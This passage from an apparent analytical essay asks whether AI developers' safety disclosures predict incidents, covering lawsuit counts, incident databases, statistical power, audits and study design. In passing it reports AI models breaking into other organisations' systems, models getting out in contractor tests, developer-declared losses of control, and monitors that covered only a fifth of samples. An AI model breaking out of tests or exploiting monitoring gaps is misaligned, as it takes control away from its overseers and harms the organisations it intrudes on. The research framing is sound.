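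Lawsuit counts can be roughly adjusted for AI use across the industry as a whole. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares the number of lawsuits over advanced AI with what businesses spend on access to the models. Since 2023, lawsuits have roughly tripled while spending has grown 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen by about 88%. This doesn't show that AI is 88% safer, because many of the lawsuits concern ordinary people using chatbots, whose use business spending doesn't include, and lawsuits often come long after the harm.

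The same delay affects the count by developer. Nine of OpenAI's 11 entries describe events from 2025, and many of them reached the database through lawsuits or criminal cases. A count restricted to 2026 therefore understates OpenAI's harms, because some of this year's haven't surfaced yet. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page now includes one added since Atherton's list ended, the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon in April 2026. His parents are suing OpenAI over his death.

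Outsiders revealed nearly all the incidents in this count. The two likely exceptions are Google's allegation that a group used Gemini for phishing, and an entry about accounts linked to China using ChatGPT for covert campaigns, which probably came from OpenAI's own monitoring. Removing these two hardly changes the result.

The bottom row of the correlation table does the reverse and counts only losses of control that developers announced themselves. OpenAI has 27, the number California says it disclosed, and Anthropic has three. The others have none, as Meta's case is excluded because the press reported it first. More open developers now look more dangerous, which is expected because the count depends on their openness.

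Even these two developers know about only some of their failures. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents, and OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. If bad behaviour was spread evenly through those runs, about four-fifths of it was in samples the monitors didn't cover.

Some cases don't fit clearly into either group. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI said it had earlier banned the suspect's account over conversations about gun violence, but it hadn't told the police until after the attack. The public learned of the shooting immediately, but some of the information about what OpenAI had known came from the company itself. A researcher would have to decide in advance how to classify such a case.

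More data would help a little. Only 23 of the 122 entries (19%) name any of the nine developers. Atherton's lists for the year to July 2026 contain 466 entries, so at the same rate a full year might provide about 88 that name one. Deepfakes, which are hard to trace to a developer, were the most common kind of entry in 2025, according to TechRound (2026).

### Ranks in June and break-ins afterwards

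The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Index on 3 June 2026. Over the next nine weeks, the public learned that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. Those companies ranked first, second and fourth overall out of nine.

Only two of the 84 ways to pick three companies from nine give ranks this high (first, second and third, or first, second and fourth), so a random draw would do it 2.4% of the time. Taken at face value, the result suggests that better grades went with worse outcomes.

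But the 2.4% assumes that the three cases were independent, and they weren't. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and the same contractor ran the tests in which Anthropic's and Meta's models got out. One chain of events could have put all three companies on the list.

The test is also a prediction only relative to what was public at the time. Anthropic's earliest break-in and the first warning signs at OpenAI came before the cutoff for evidence, but the reviewers couldn't have known about them. The reviewers were therefore predicting which companies would later disclose a break-in rather than which would have one.

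The other six companies, including third-placed Google DeepMind, haven't reported any break-ins, but they may have had some. If a company had none, that may be because it runs fewer hacking tests.

Future studies will have to use the grades as published in July. If reviewers lower the grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the next edition because of the break-ins, the new grades will appear to have predicted the break-ins.

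### How many developers a study would need

Suppose openness and safety really do have a correlation of 0.3, which would be useful to a buyer but far from decisive. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, can estimate the number of developers needed from

*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ *z*)², where *z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)).

Here *r* is the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For *r* = 0.3, *z* is about 0.31, and the required sample is about 85 developers.

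| True correlation | Developers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 783 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.82 | 9 |

(The formula is for ordinary correlations. Rank correlations need slightly more developers.)

A researcher would need scores for about 85 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the 5% significance level. There aren't that many developers of advanced AI with published scores. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The AI Safety Index covers nine, which would give a researcher only about a 12% chance of detecting the same correlation.

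A small study that finds a statistically significant correlation is likely to overstate it. With nine developers, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant positive result will be more than double that.

The result from the first test has the same weakness. The correlation of 0.82 among nine companies has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.96. For the correlation of 0.32 among the other six, the interval is -0.66 to 0.90.

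### Independent audits as a source of data

Better data may improve the test more than adding more companies to the sample. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether the developer's answers are true and count incidents it never published.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of this kind. The auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before the company releases it. The proposal grades audits by how far readers can trust them:

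| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them | The best of current practice |
| 2 | More access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements | Suggested as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

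An audit would let researchers measure accuracy separately from precision. Suppose two developers each make 50 checkable claims in their safety documents, and an auditor tests 20 from each. If 19 of the first developer's tested claims are true and only 11 of the second's, the first developer's documents deserve much more trust, even though both might earn the same score for precision.

Audits could still make open developers look worse, because a level 2 auditor will probably find more incidents than a level 1 auditor. A fair comparison needs the same audit level, period and number of records for every developer.

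Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into box-ticking. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and an official body to oversee the auditors. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems and might benefit from more demand for audits, but that doesn't weaken the case for checking companies' claims.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model or its monitoring within days, so a researcher should match each incident to the most recent audit before it.

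### Designing a better study

A better study would follow the same developers for several years and test whether a change in what a developer writes comes before a change in its safety. This would control for lasting differences between developers, such as Google being larger and more famous than Mistral. But a developer's models also become more capable over time, so the researcher would need to compare each developer's changes with those at other developers in the same months.

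Following 12 developers for eight half-years gives 96 observations. If half of the variation in safety comes from lasting differences between companies, those observations provide only about as much information for comparing one developer with another as 21 independent observations would (96 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5)). Comparing each developer with its own past makes better use of the data, but only if developers change what they write often enough.

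Outsiders should find the failures used to measure safety. An outside team could give every new model the same tasks, including chances to break rules, and search the same number of test records from each developer. Reports from victims would add harms that the tests missed. Researchers could still count developers' disclosures, but only as a measure of candour.

The answers need separate scores for precision about dangers, precision about safeguards, and candour. Scorers shouldn't know the company's name or its incident record, although they may recognise a famous framework. Auditors would then check a random sample of the claims.

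**Using the law's timetable.** New disclosure laws could help to show whether requiring precise answers makes developers safer. California's strictest duties apply only to developers above certain levels of revenue and computing power, so companies come under them at different times. Suppose outside testers find the following numbers of failures per 10,000 tasks (the figures are invented):

| Developers | Before | After | Change |
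|---|---|---|---|
| Newly covered by the law | 20 | 14 | -6 |
| Not yet covered | 20 | 17 | -3 |

Everyone improved by at least three, so only the extra three could be due to the law. This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved equally, which may not be true because a company usually crosses the threshold when it is growing fast and training larger models. The law also requires incident reports and lets the state impose penalties, so an improvement wouldn't prove that precise writing caused it.

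Such an effect has some precedent. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The mines were already reporting those records elsewhere, so wider publicity may have mattered more than new information.

The researcher should publish the analysis plan before seeing the results, as drug companies must for many trials. It would specify the disclosure score, the kinds of incident, the dates and how to treat developers with no incidents. The ten correlations above between scores and incident counts run from -0.92 to 0.67, and each is defensible, so a researcher without a published plan could report only the most striking one.

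A cheaper study could begin now with the data that Allmendinger and colleagues have released. The data cover 328 companies, well above the 85 needed to detect a correlation of 0.3. A researcher could score how precisely each company writes about AI in one year's filing, then count the incidents that outsiders report the next year, keeping companies with no incidents in the sample. But five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, and many of the other companies only use AI that someone else built. The results would apply more to companies that use AI than to the few that develop the most advanced models.
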